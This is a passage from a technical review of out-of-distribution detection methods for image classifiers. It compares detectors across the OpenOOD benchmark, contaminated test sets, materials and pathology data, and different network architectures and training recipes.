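| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TinyImageNet, 20 held-out classes |
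| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | as for CIFAR-10 | as for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | OpenImage-O, held-out images |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | as for ImageNet-200 | as for ImageNet-200 | as for ImageNet-200 |

For CIFAR, the datasets are grouped by content. The near sets show objects, as CIFAR does, while the far sets show digits, surfaces or scenes. ImageNet's classes are too varied for this, so Zhang and colleagues put the datasets on which detectors did worst into the near group. "Near-OOD" on ImageNet therefore means little more than "hard for existing detectors". The earlier version by Yang and colleagues counted iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near, so near-OOD results on ImageNet are not comparable between the two versions.

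FPR95 values are not comparable either, because Yang and colleagues, unlike Zhang and colleagues, treat ID inputs as the positive class. Version 1.5 also trains three networks for each ID dataset except ImageNet, for which it uses one public network.

OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), went online with version 1.5 in June 2023. Zhang and colleagues planned a version 2 that would add object detection, segmentation and language tasks.

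### No single winner

The table gives AUROCs from version 1.5 for detectors described earlier.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 80.3% | 91.7% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
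| GradNorm | 54.9% | 57.6% | 72.8% | 84.3% | 73.0% | 90.3% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 81.9% | 92.3% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 74.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 82.6% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 78.7% | 91.3% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
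| GRAM | 58.7% | 71.7% | 67.7% | 71.2% | 61.7% | 79.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best. KNN scores about 15 points higher than ASH on CIFAR-10 but six or seven points lower on ImageNet. No method in the table beats MSP on near-OOD data for ImageNet-200.

GradNorm's results vary most. With a ResNet-18, it is barely better than chance on CIFAR-10 but reaches 84.3% on far-OOD data for ImageNet-200. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it beats MSP by five points on far-OOD data. GradNorm multiplies the feature norm by a distance from uniform. That distance should rank inputs much as MSP does, and MSP does well on CIFAR-10, so the feature norm is probably responsible for the poor result there. Huang and colleagues got good CIFAR-10 results from GradNorm with a ResNet-20, so the ID dataset alone doesn't explain the poor result.

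With the same network, KNN can beat MSP on far-OOD data but do worse than MSP on near-OOD data. On ImageNet-200, it is 3.0 points better on far-OOD data and 1.8 points worse on near-OOD data. On ImageNet, both differences are about five points. On CIFAR-10, KNN beats MSP on both kinds of data.

An average over all the OOD sets would hide that loss. Across the five ImageNet sets, KNN averages higher than MSP (82.5% against 81.5%) because three of the five are far-OOD. ViM averages 84.4%, although it is four points worse than MSP on near-OOD data. Many papers test mainly on sets that version 1.5 classifies as far-OOD, so their averages are weak evidence of how well a detector handles unknown classes that resemble known ones.

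When the ID dataset changes from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-200, the architecture stays the same, but the number of classes rises from 10 to 200, the images get larger, the OOD sets change, and classification accuracy falls from 95.1% to 86.4%. The table can't show which of these differences matters most.

### Tuning and resized images

Zhang and colleagues choose each detector's hyperparameters by its AUROC on validation outliers, which come from the same source as one of the test sets. For CIFAR that source is TinyImageNet, a near-OOD set, and for ImageNet it is OpenImage-O, a far-OOD set. If a detector needs different settings for near- and far-OOD data, this tuning will tend to favour near-OOD results on CIFAR and far-OOD results on ImageNet. MSP and energy have no hyperparameters to tune, so they cannot benefit.

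The source of the outliers matters even more when a method trains on them. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about a set of sample outliers. With CIFAR-100 as ID and sample outliers similar to TinyImageNet, it reached an AUROC of 88.3% on near-OOD data, compared with 81.1% for the maximum logit. On far-OOD data, its AUROC was only 81.4%, below the 82.9% of the relative Mahalanobis distance. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers shared classes with the test outliers, and Zhang and colleagues say this overlap turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

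Resizing can also make outliers easier to detect. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so testers have to shrink most other photographs to match, and careless resizing leaves artefacts that a detector can pick up, as PID probably did on ImageNet-Resize. Version 1.5 leaves out the resized copies of LSUN and TinyImageNet that earlier papers often used. This may partly explain why GRAM does so much worse here than in Sastry and Oore's own tests, since a measure of texture should pick up resizing artefacts easily. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is a cleaner test because both come from the same collection of tiny images.

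### Known objects in the OOD sets

An OOD test set can also contain objects from the known classes. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet. They found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. The rates were much lower for OpenImage-O (4.9%) and iNaturalist (2.5%).

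Sometimes the labels overlap. For example, Places has a class for hayfields and ImageNet has one for hay. In other cases, the picture also contains a known object, such as a plate beside a table knife.

Suppose an OOD set has 100 images, 40 of which contain a known object. Two detectors, each with its threshold set to accept 95% of the ID test images, give these results:

| Detector | Accepted, 40 images with known objects | Accepted, 60 true outliers | FPR95, all images | FPR95, cleaned set |
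|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 36 | 12 | 48% | 20% |
| Weaker | 16 | 24 | 40% | 40% |

Removing the 40 images doesn't change the thresholds, which depend only on ID images. But the stronger detector goes from eight points worse to 20 points better, because the original test counted 36 reasonable decisions as errors.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give a real example, a photograph of a flying fox (a kind of bat) with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer recognised the oranges, one of ImageNet's classes, and its confidence was high enough to accept the image. A ResNet-50 wrongly predicted a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough to reject the image, which counted as correctly detecting an outlier.

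Cleaning the sets improved the results of both detectors tested on a Vision Transformer, with a larger gain for Mahalanobis distance than for MSP. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively.

A low FPR95 can be a bad sign when the out-of-distribution test set includes images of known objects. The gradient scores of Wu and colleagues had an FPR95 as low as 35% on Places. If 59.5% of the Places images contain a known object, a detector with that FPR95 must reject at least two fifths of the images with known objects.

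This reasoning depends on counting an image as ID whenever it contains any known object, as Bitterwolf and colleagues do. Someone who wants the classifier to identify the main subject might prefer to flag the flying fox image despite the oranges. Their dataset, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes and avoids the dispute because none of its images contain ImageNet objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image themselves, with a Vision Transformer's top five predictions displayed as a reminder of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and left out doubtful cases. They chose the classes to be varied and difficult, so NINCO is not a random sample of unknown things.

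OpenOOD v1.5 averages results on NINCO and SSB-hard, so contamination in SSB-hard limits the near-OOD AUROC a detector can reach. Suppose a detector scores every true outlier in SSB-hard below every ID image and scores the contaminated images like ordinary ID images. With 41.6% contamination, its AUROC on SSB-hard would be 0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50%, or 79.2%, and its FPR95 would be 39.5%. Even with a perfect result on NINCO, its average near-OOD AUROC would be 89.6%. These limits are approximate, because the 41.6% comes from a sample and OpenOOD uses 980 of SSB-hard's 1,000 classes.

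### Familiar classes that look different

In the full-spectrum setting, changed images of known classes count as ID. Zhang and colleagues add three kinds of images to the ImageNet test set for this setting: 10,000 images with corruptions such as blur, drawings and other artistic renderings, and newly collected ordinary photographs. The OOD sets stay the same.

The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points. The changed images make up 50,000 of the 95,000 ID images. AUROC on a mixed ID set is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts, so we can calculate each detector's AUROC on the changed images alone.

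| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Near, changed images only | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum | Far, changed images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47% | 85.2% | 72.3% | 61% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 53% | 90.3% | 83.5% | 77% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 50% | 90.9% | 83.0% | 76% |

On near-OOD data, MSP scores the changed images slightly lower than the outliers, and the other two methods perform close to chance. MSP does better than GradNorm on near-OOD data in the standard setting but worse here.

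MOS, a training-time method that groups the classes into broader categories, had the smallest fall, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

Zhang and colleagues object to flagging changed images because a person would still recognise the dog, and because the system throws away predictions that may be correct. But the network's accuracy drops from 76.2% to 54.4% in the full-spectrum setting, which implies it classifies only about 35% of the changed images correctly. A user who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers may want many of these images flagged.

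### Materials

Post-hoc detectors did far worse on a task without images or classes. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 of them on graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms connected to their neighbours and predict a numerical property such as refractive index. MSP and energy have no direct counterpart here because a single number has no class probabilities. The test included KNN, feature norm, Mahalanobis distance, ViM's residual, and ReAct and ASH combined with distance scores, but no gradient-based detectors.

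Each test splits the materials by composition or crystal structure, for example into those with and without oxygen. The larger group serves as ID data and the smaller as OOD data. Yu and colleagues combined five properties, four architectures and 15 such splits, which gave 264 settings after they dropped groups that were too small.

The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 49.6% to 53.1%, and none averaged more than 55% on any architecture. The best detector used the highest cosine similarity to any training material and reached 55.6% on the composition tests alone.

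The network's average error was higher on OOD materials than on ID ones in only 153 of the 264 settings, so these averages include many settings with little reason to raise an alarm. In those 153 settings, the cosine detector still averaged only 54.9%, but it did better where the error rose more. In a linear fit, doubling the ratio of OOD to ID error was associated with an 18-point increase in AUROC.

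A low AUROC could mean that the features lack the information needed to separate ID from OOD inputs, or that they contain it and the score doesn't use it. To find out which, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a *probe*, on labelled ID and OOD features.

| Property | Probe | Average of 15 detectors | Cosine detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 59.9% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
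| Shear modulus | 60.0% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| Bulk modulus | 49.4% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| Perovskite formation energy | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| Phonon frequency | 49.9% | 50.2% | 50.6% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on the first two properties to the detectors and the failures on the other three to the features. Their conclusion about the detectors depends on comparing the probe with the detectors' average. The probe is only three or four points better than the cosine detector, less than the five-point gap they require for this diagnosis.

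A successful probe also doesn't prove that a detector could succeed without outliers to train on. Suppose ID features are spread evenly from −10 to 10 along one direction, and OOD features lie between 4 and 6. A probe can reach an AUROC of 75% by learning that OOD values tend to be higher. But a detector that measures density or distance to neighbours would score values between 4 and 6 the same as the rest of the range, so its AUROC would be 50%.

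Even a nonlinear probe failed on the other three properties, which suggests that the features lack the information. Yu and colleagues suggest that predicting bulk modulus requires only coarse quantities such as density and average bond stiffness. However, carbides tend to be stiff and halides soft, so even the predicted modulus should separate some of the groups better than chance.

An error in the data processing could also explain the bulk modulus results. The shear and bulk modulus tests use the same number of materials and the same 15 divisions. For shear modulus, the average error was at least a quarter higher on OOD materials with every architecture, but for bulk modulus the ID and OOD errors were practically equal. Assigning materials to the ID and OOD groups at random would also produce equal errors and probes that perform at chance.

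Another reason to check is that two of the 15 divisions, "cubic" and "high symmetry", follow the same rule but have different published errors. For refractive index, one architecture has an ID error of 0.49 with the first and 0.34 with the second.

### Pathology slides

Detectors did better on medical images, but their ranking was different again. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) used slides of two common lung cancers as ID data and slides of other cancers as OOD data. They trained a ResNet-18 on features from large pretrained pathology models to tell the two lung cancers apart, then applied 40 existing methods, including many post-hoc detectors.

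The table gives results for features that describe a whole slide. Brain cancer counts as far-OOD. Pancreatic cancer counts as near-OOD because its tissue resembles one of the lung cancers.

| Detector | Brain, AUROC | Brain, FPR95 | Pancreas, AUROC | Pancreas, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.5% | 84.2% | 80.9% | 79.0% |
| GradNorm | 68.7% | 83.8% | 80.9% | 75.2% |
| KNN | 78.4% | 88.6% | 80.9% | 80.8% |
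| ViM | 86.4% | 58.9% | 87.4% | 55.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 94.9% | 33.3% | 91.1% | 51.1% |

Mahalanobis distance is the best detector in this table, though it is among the worst on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. GradNorm detects brain cancer less well than pancreatic cancer, even though brain cancer was supposed to be easier, so biological similarity is a poor guide to difficulty for this detector. The ranking also depends on the measure, since on brain cancer KNN has an AUROC ten points higher than GradNorm's but a worse FPR95.

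The AUROC on brain cancer fell from 94.9% to 73.8% for Mahalanobis distance and from 78.4% to 58.8% for KNN when features were computed from small patches of each slide and then combined. The slides were the same, so the drops must come from the features or the classifier trained on them.

Kahya and colleagues' own detector, ZIO, compares a slide with one prototype per class, made by combining the features of a single example slide with a text description of the cancer. Using whole-slide features, it reached 98.9% on brain cancer and 96.6% on pancreatic cancer. They attribute its lead to the method itself because every detector started from the same pretrained features. But ZIO uses those features directly, while the post-hoc detectors use a ResNet-18 trained on top of them. That network was trained only to separate two lung cancers, so it could have discarded information irrelevant to that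 task, including signs of other diseases.

A version of ZIO without the text supports this explanation. It measures only the cosine similarity to one example slide per class, yet it averaged 96.8% on brain cancer and 94.0% on pancreatic cancer, better than every detector in the table. Running KNN and Mahalanobis distance directly on the pretrained features would show how much of the gap comes from the scores and how much from the ResNet-18.

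## How much depends on the architecture and the training recipe

OpenOOD v1.5 tests its ImageNet detectors on a single public ResNet-50, so its ranking may reflect that network as much as ImageNet. Müller and Hein ran their detectors on 44 public ImageNet classifiers, which shows how much the results can vary between classifiers. The table gives FPR95 averaged over NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

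| Detector | Average of 44 networks | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-S | 90.7% | 40.6% (contrastive ResNet-50) | 99.9% (SwinV2-S) |
| Energy | 53.0% | 22.6% (EVA02-L) | 95.9% (ResNet-50) |
| MSP | 52.7% | 27.0% (EVA02-L) | 72.0% (ResNet-50) |
| ReAct | 51.0% | 22.4% (EVA02-L) | 99.6% (ResNet-101) |
| KNN | 48.9% | 25.8% (EVA02-L) | 77.8% (MLP-Mixer) |
| ViM | 41.9% | 18.0% (EVA02-L) | 72.0% (contrastive ResNet-50) |

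ASH-S had an FPR95 above 95% on 25 of the 44 networks, which is worse than random scores would give. Yet on the contrastive ResNet-50, it was the best detector in the table and ViM was the worst. Negative feature values can disrupt the scaling factor in ASH-S, which may explain many of its failures on transformers. They cannot explain its FPR95 of about 80% on three ordinary ResNets, whose features are never negative.

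Most detectors did best on EVA02-L, a large, extensively pretrained Vision Transformer that classifies 90.1% of ImageNet correctly. Architecture, size, pretraining data and recipe vary together in this collection, so the averages can't show which of them matters.

### One architecture, different training

Two of the 44 networks are ResNet-50s. One reaches 80.9% accuracy on ImageNet, which suggests a modern training recipe, since the original recipe gives about 76%. The other learned its features with a supervised contrastive loss and reaches 78.7%.

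| Detector | ResNet-50, 80.9% accuracy | ResNet-50, contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 95.5% |
| ViM | 53.1% | 72.0% |
| KNN | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| MSP | 72.0% | 54.0% |
| ASH-S | 80.3% | 40.6% |
| Energy | 95.9% | 47.3% |
| ReAct | 99.4% | 42.1% |

The ranking of the detectors is almost reversed on the second network. The best detector for the first network would accept nearly all the outliers on the second.

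Fine-tuning alone can have a similar effect. The Vision Transformers augreg and augreg2 started from the same pretrained checkpoint, but ViM's FPR95 is 26.9% on augreg and 53.9% on augreg2. Energy also gets worse, from 33.7% to 45.9%, while KNN improves from 54.3% to 47.5%.

### Fifty-six versions of ResNet-50

Krumpl and colleagues studied the training recipe on a larger scale, testing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet. The networks are the original, 15 from one adversarial training study, 22 with various augmentations, seven with contrastive or other self-supervised training, ten with modern recipes that combine many ingredients, and one with frozen random filters. The eight OOD sets are the five above, MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing, and a collection of synthetic images.

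The detectors' hyperparameters were retuned for each network using validation outliers, so when a detector fails on a new training recipe, the cause is not simply a percentile carried over from the old one.

Across all the networks, a classifier's accuracy is almost uncorrelated with its AUROC for detecting unknown classes (rank correlation 0.04). The two tend to rise together up to the original network's accuracy of 76.2%, with a correlation of 0.38, but above that the correlation is −0.08. Comparing individual networks is more informative, and the table gives each one's AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD sets.

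| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strength 5 | 56.2% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial, strength 1 | 70.5% | 86.0% |
| Same procedure, strength 0 | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| timm A1 | 80.1% | 84.7% |
| timm A1h | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The rise comes mostly from adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. Stronger alterations lower both accuracy and AUROC. The fall comes from particular recipes rather than accuracy itself. AugMix and MixUp have the same accuracy, but their mean AUROCs differ by nearly six points. The recipes A1 and A1h, from the image-model library timm, differ by nine points at almost the same accuracy.

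The pattern also varies between detectors. The rise is steep for MSP and GEN but modest for KNN and fDBD. The fall is large for SCALE and ReAct but negligible for GEN and GRAM.

Calibration doesn't predict detection performance much better. Calibration error, the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, has a correlation of −0.17 with AUROC. The correlation is −0.33 among the adversarially trained networks, and Krumpl and colleagues found little or no correlation in the other groups.

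### Splitting up the variance

Krumpl and colleagues compared these influences with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC among the network, the detector, the category of OOD data, and their combinations. A combination can affect AUROC even when its parts have no effect on average. Suppose detector X has an AUROC of 90% on network 1 and 80% on network 2, while detector Y has 80% and 90%. Both detectors and both networks average 85%, so all the variation comes from the *interaction*, meaning which detector is used with which network.

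| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2% |
| Network and detector together | 21.1% |
| Network alone | 9.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |
| Detector and OOD category together | 5.3% |
| Network and OOD category together | 3.4% |
| All three together | 8.7% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

The type of outlier (near, far, extreme or synthetic) matters most for detection performance. The pairing of network and detector comes second, and accounts for three times as much of the variation as the detector alone. A detector's average performance is therefore a weak guide to how well it will work on a particular network.

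An interaction with many combinations explains some variance by chance. We can estimate how much by dividing a term's share of the variance by its published F-value, which compares the term with the unexplained variation. This gives about 2.5% for the pairing of network and detector, far below the 21.1% observed. For the three-way interaction, it gives 7.5%, most of the 8.7% observed. The three-way interaction may therefore be mostly noise, although Krumpl and colleagues call it systematic.

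The shares also depend on what the study includes. Without the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors do poorly, the pairing's share rises to about a third and the OOD category's falls below 7%. Without the far-OOD sets, the pairing's share is only 16.5%. A different mix of training recipes would also change the shares.

### How SCALE can rank first and still be unreliable

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors by AUROC on each of the 56 networks, then averaged each detector's ranks. SCALE had the best average rank, at 5.15, while GRAM had 6.54. The paper describes GRAM as second but also lists NNGuide, ASH and fDBD directly after SCALE, so GRAM's exact place is unclear.

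An average rank of 5.15 means that about four other detectors typically beat SCALE. SCALE still has the best average rank because different detectors beat it on different networks. The published confidence intervals imply that SCALE's rank has a standard deviation of about four places, and GRAM's between two and three. Ranks also don't measure the size of the gaps between detectors, and SCALE can rank first with a poor AUROC on a network where every detector is poor.

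The choice of networks probably helps SCALE too. Five of the adversarially trained networks were trained on images with little or no alteration and have almost the original accuracy, so they are likely to resemble the original network. Only ten networks were trained with modern combined recipes, so the overall ranking is a weaker guide for classifiers trained that way.

GRAM's good rank is surprising because it was among the worst detectors on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, which follows the original method and includes the intermediate layers. They also used different OOD sets. Digits and synthetic images may be easy to recognise from early layers, which GRAM uses and most other detectors do not. The training recipe made the most difference on these supposedly easy images.

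GRAM lost an average of 1.7 AUROC points relative to the original network, and fDBD lost 2.2. SCALE, ASH, ReAct, DICE and GradNorm each did best or nearly best on the original network. Krumpl and colleagues argue that researchers developed such detectors on ordinarily trained networks and fitted them to those networks' features. A small test on four Vision Transformers trained only on ImageNet gave similar results. KNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis distance held up fairly well, while the activation-shaping detectors got much worse.

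### What the recipes do to the features

MixUp blends two training images and their labels, so an image that is half dog and half truck has a target of 0.5 for each class. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and splits the label in proportion to area. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with stronger augmentation, weights averaged over training, and *label smoothing*, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the others.

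Krumpl and colleagues compared the features of networks trained in these ways. From the original network through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2, the features became less spread out and their average length fell. With TorchVision 2, the share of activations close to zero was more than a hundred times higher than in the original network. On iNaturalist, detection got worse at every step:

| Training | Maximum logit, FPR95 | ReAct, FPR95 |
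|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct depends on an activation pattern that changed with the training recipe. It had been much better than the maximum logit, but with TorchVision 2 it was worse than the maximum logit.

The loss function may explain why the logits become less informative. With ordinary labels, cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's logit moves further above the rest, so training always favors larger logits. If label smoothing sets a target of 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the 999 others, the loss is lowest when the gap between the logits is log(0.9001/0.0001), or 9.1, and a wider gap raises it. MixUp goes further, since an even blend of two images from different classes should have equal logits for those classes. Familiar images are then less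 likely to stand out by having large logits.

Sparse features can also disable SCALE. If more than 85% of the activations were zero for every image, the largest 15% would account for the whole sum, and SCALE would multiply every feature vector by the same number.

These changes can affect both of GradNorm's factors, the feature norm U and the distance from uniform V. Halving every U leaves the ranking unchanged, so shorter features alone are not a problem. GradNorm performs worse if ID images no longer have longer features than OOD images, or if softer labels make the predictions for the two groups less distinct. This explanation is consistent with GradNorm's good result on the original network, but Krumpl and colleagues did not measure U and V separately for each recipe.

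### Does GradNorm suit transformers?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, report that gradient-based scores do better on networks with weak neural collapse, such as fine-tuned Vision Transformers. They compared 22 scores on a VGG-13 convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned, pretrained Vision Transformer. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. They used CLIP to sort six OOD sets into near, mid and far groups for each ID dataset.

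The top group for each combination contains the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. On the VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit led on near-OOD data. Fdbd and CTM, which uses cosines to typical class features, became stronger as the OOD data got further from the ID data. On the Vision Transformer, the leaders were mostly scores based on residuals or reconstruction error, such as ViM and kernel PCA. GradNorm reached the top group in only one of the transformer's twelve combinations, far-OOD data with TinyImageNet as ID.

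Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, tested nine detectors on 45 ImageNet classifiers. GradNorm's error rate was 34.0 points higher than MSP's with a Swin-B, another transformer. It was also 20.7 points higher with a VGG-19, a convolutional network, so the problem is not confined to transformers.

The two studies measure different things. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use AUGRC, the average share of inputs that the detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong as the threshold moves from accepting nothing to accepting everything. They leave out misclassified ID images in their OOD tests. If π is the share of OOD inputs, the measure then works out to

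AUGRC = π²/2 + π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

On any one test set, it therefore ranks detectors exactly as AUROC does.

Zhu and colleagues instead set the threshold to accept 99% of the correctly classified training images. Their error rate counts correct predictions that the detector rejects and wrong predictions that it accepts, including errors on ordinary, corrupted or stylised images of ImageNet classes. This threshold depends on the lowest training scores, so a few familiar images with short feature vectors could lower GradNorm's threshold enough to accept most outliers, even if its overall ranking were good.

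The transformers also differ in design, pretraining and ID data, so these results can all be correct without showing whether GradNorm generally works on transformers. The earlier tests by Lee and colleagues are better evidence that its performance depends on the network. In those tests, GradNorm did very well on a ResNet but worse than chance on a DenseNet trained on the same data.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept the network fixed and projected each feature vector onto the main directions of its predicted class before computing the score. On the Vision Transformer, this improved GradNorm in 25 of 32 comparisons and raised the number of top groups it reached from one to four. Variation outside those directions had apparently obscured the score. On the VGG-13, a single set of directions for all classes was more useful, improving fDBD, CTM and NNGuide in 70% to 80% of comparisons.

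### Can neural collapse predict the right detector?

Neural collapse offers a more general explanation than architecture. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the mismatch between the last layer's weight vectors and the class means, which is zero under full collapse. This mismatch averaged between 0.03 and 0.13 on the VGG-13, depending on the dataset, and between 0.85 and 1.27 on the Vision Transformer. Scores that compare features with class means or decision boundaries make more sense when the network has arranged its features around them.

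Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar detector rankings. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across four kinds of training and remained significant after controlling for classification performance.

They then used eight such measurements to predict which detectors would do well on a new network, without using any outliers from that network. They fitted the predictor to VGG-13s and applied it to ResNet-18s, where it selected about eight of the 22 scores for each network. The table shows how far the best selected score fell short of the best of all 22, in AUGRC units.

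| OOD data | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Always CTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The paper's main result is that the shortlist reduces this shortfall by 55% to 80% compared with CTM, the strongest fixed detector. But eight detectors are more likely than one to include a good choice. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the reduction is 36% for near- and mid-OOD data and 65% for far-OOD data. The user still has to choose among the eight without knowing which is best.

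The predictions did not hold for less similar networks. On 47 ImageNet classifiers and on fine-tuned Vision Transformers, random shortlists of detectors did about as well as the predicted ones. Collapse may help explain differences between related convolutional networks, but measuring it is not yet a general way to choose a detector. The evidence is also only correlational, since nobody in this study trained the same network to different degrees of collapse and checked whether the best detector changed as expected.

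### Which part of the training matters?

**Mixing augmentations** have the strongest evidence against them, because Krumpl and colleagues compared networks that differ mainly in the augmentation. But these were existing checkpoints, so they may also differ in training length or other settings. The results suggest that blended labels matter more than blended images.

| Augmentation | What it blends | Mean AUROC |
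|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Altered copies of one image, same label | 89.7% |
| RegMixup | Two images and their labels, alongside ordinary images | 88.1% |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | An image with abstract patterns, same label | 88.1% |
| MixUp | Two images and their labels | 84.1% |
| CutMix | Two images and their labels | 79.7% |

AugMix and PixMix alter the images heavily but leave the labels unchanged, and detection remains good. RegMixup uses the same blends as MixUp but also trains on ordinary images with ordinary labels, and it avoids most of the drop in detection performance seen with MixUp. A direct test of the labels' effect would be to train otherwise identical networks on the same blended images with different labels.

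**Label smoothing** could plausibly affect detection by lowering a network's confidence, but these studies don't test it separately. TorchVision 2 combines it with MixUp and CutMix. TorchVision 2 and A1h have the highest calibration errors of the 56 networks, at 41% and 44%. Both have accuracies above 80%, so errors that large must come mainly from too little confidence, which softened labels would produce. Low confidence can't fully explain weak detection, though, because the timm recipe A3 has a calibration error of only 6.6% but a mean AUROC of 79.1%.

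**Normalisation layers** clearly affect the features, but the type of layer does not determine which detector works. Vision Transformers usually apply layer normalisation just before the classifier. This standardises each feature vector, and every vector would have the same L2 length without the learned scales and offsets that follow. Yet feature lengths vary widely in augreg2 and hardly at all in augreg, though both models have the same architecture. ReAct's gains don't depend on one type of layer, since they also appeared with group and weight normalisation.

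**Activation functions** are the least tested of the proposed causes. Signed features can break the formulas of ASH-S and SCALE, but they don't always ruin the results. In Müller and Hein's comparison, ASH-S had an FPR95 of 49.3% on a large Vision Transformer, much better than the 80% on three ResNets with ReLU. Training the same network with different activation functions would show how much of the gap they cause.

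**Pretraining** can be examined by pairing networks from the same comparison. Five base-size architectures appear both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k: ConvNeXt, ConvNeXtV2, DeiT3, SwinV2 and the augreg Vision Transformer. These are the average FPR95s:

| Detector | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k first |
|---|---|---|
| ASH-S | 97.5% | 91.0% |
| Energy | 74.0% | 38.2% |
| MSP | 61.3% | 44.8% |
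| KNN | 59.7% | 40.6% |
| ViM | 51.5% | 31.1% |

Every detector does better with pretraining, but energy improves the most, enough to overtake MSP. The two models in each pair may also differ in their fine-tuning settings, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

Pretraining without extra data gave no such benefit in the 56-network study. The seven self-supervised or contrastive ResNet-50s learned only from ImageNet, and their mean AUROCs ranged from 79.0% to 88.0%, below the 88.9% of the network with adversarial strength 0. Pretraining MoCo v3, a self-supervised method, for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised its mean AUROC only from 84.1% to 85.6%.

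The extra data may help partly because they include the OOD classes. SSB-hard takes its OOD classes from ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on that dataset may have learned to recognise them before fine-tuning. Pretraining also lowered energy's FPR95 on NINCO, from 89.4% to 43.0% with ConvNeXt and from 87.8% to 55.9% with DeiT3, but NINCO's classes can also occur in ImageNet-21k, even when the photographs are different. Pretraining on a version of ImageNet-21k without the OOD test classes would be needed to separate the effect of better features from that of having already seen those classes.

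## Whether these scores measure being out of distribution

Changing a network's training recipe or pretraining data can raise a detector's AUROC by many points. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that such gains do not fix a basic fault, which is that a classifier trained only on its own classes need not learn what separates them from everything else.

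Output scores such as MSP measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to assign. Energy does so only roughly, because it also depends on the size of the logits. Feature scores such as Mahalanobis distance measure how far h lies from the training features, in a space that training shaped to separate the known classes. The user wants to know whether the input came from the training distribution, which is a different question.

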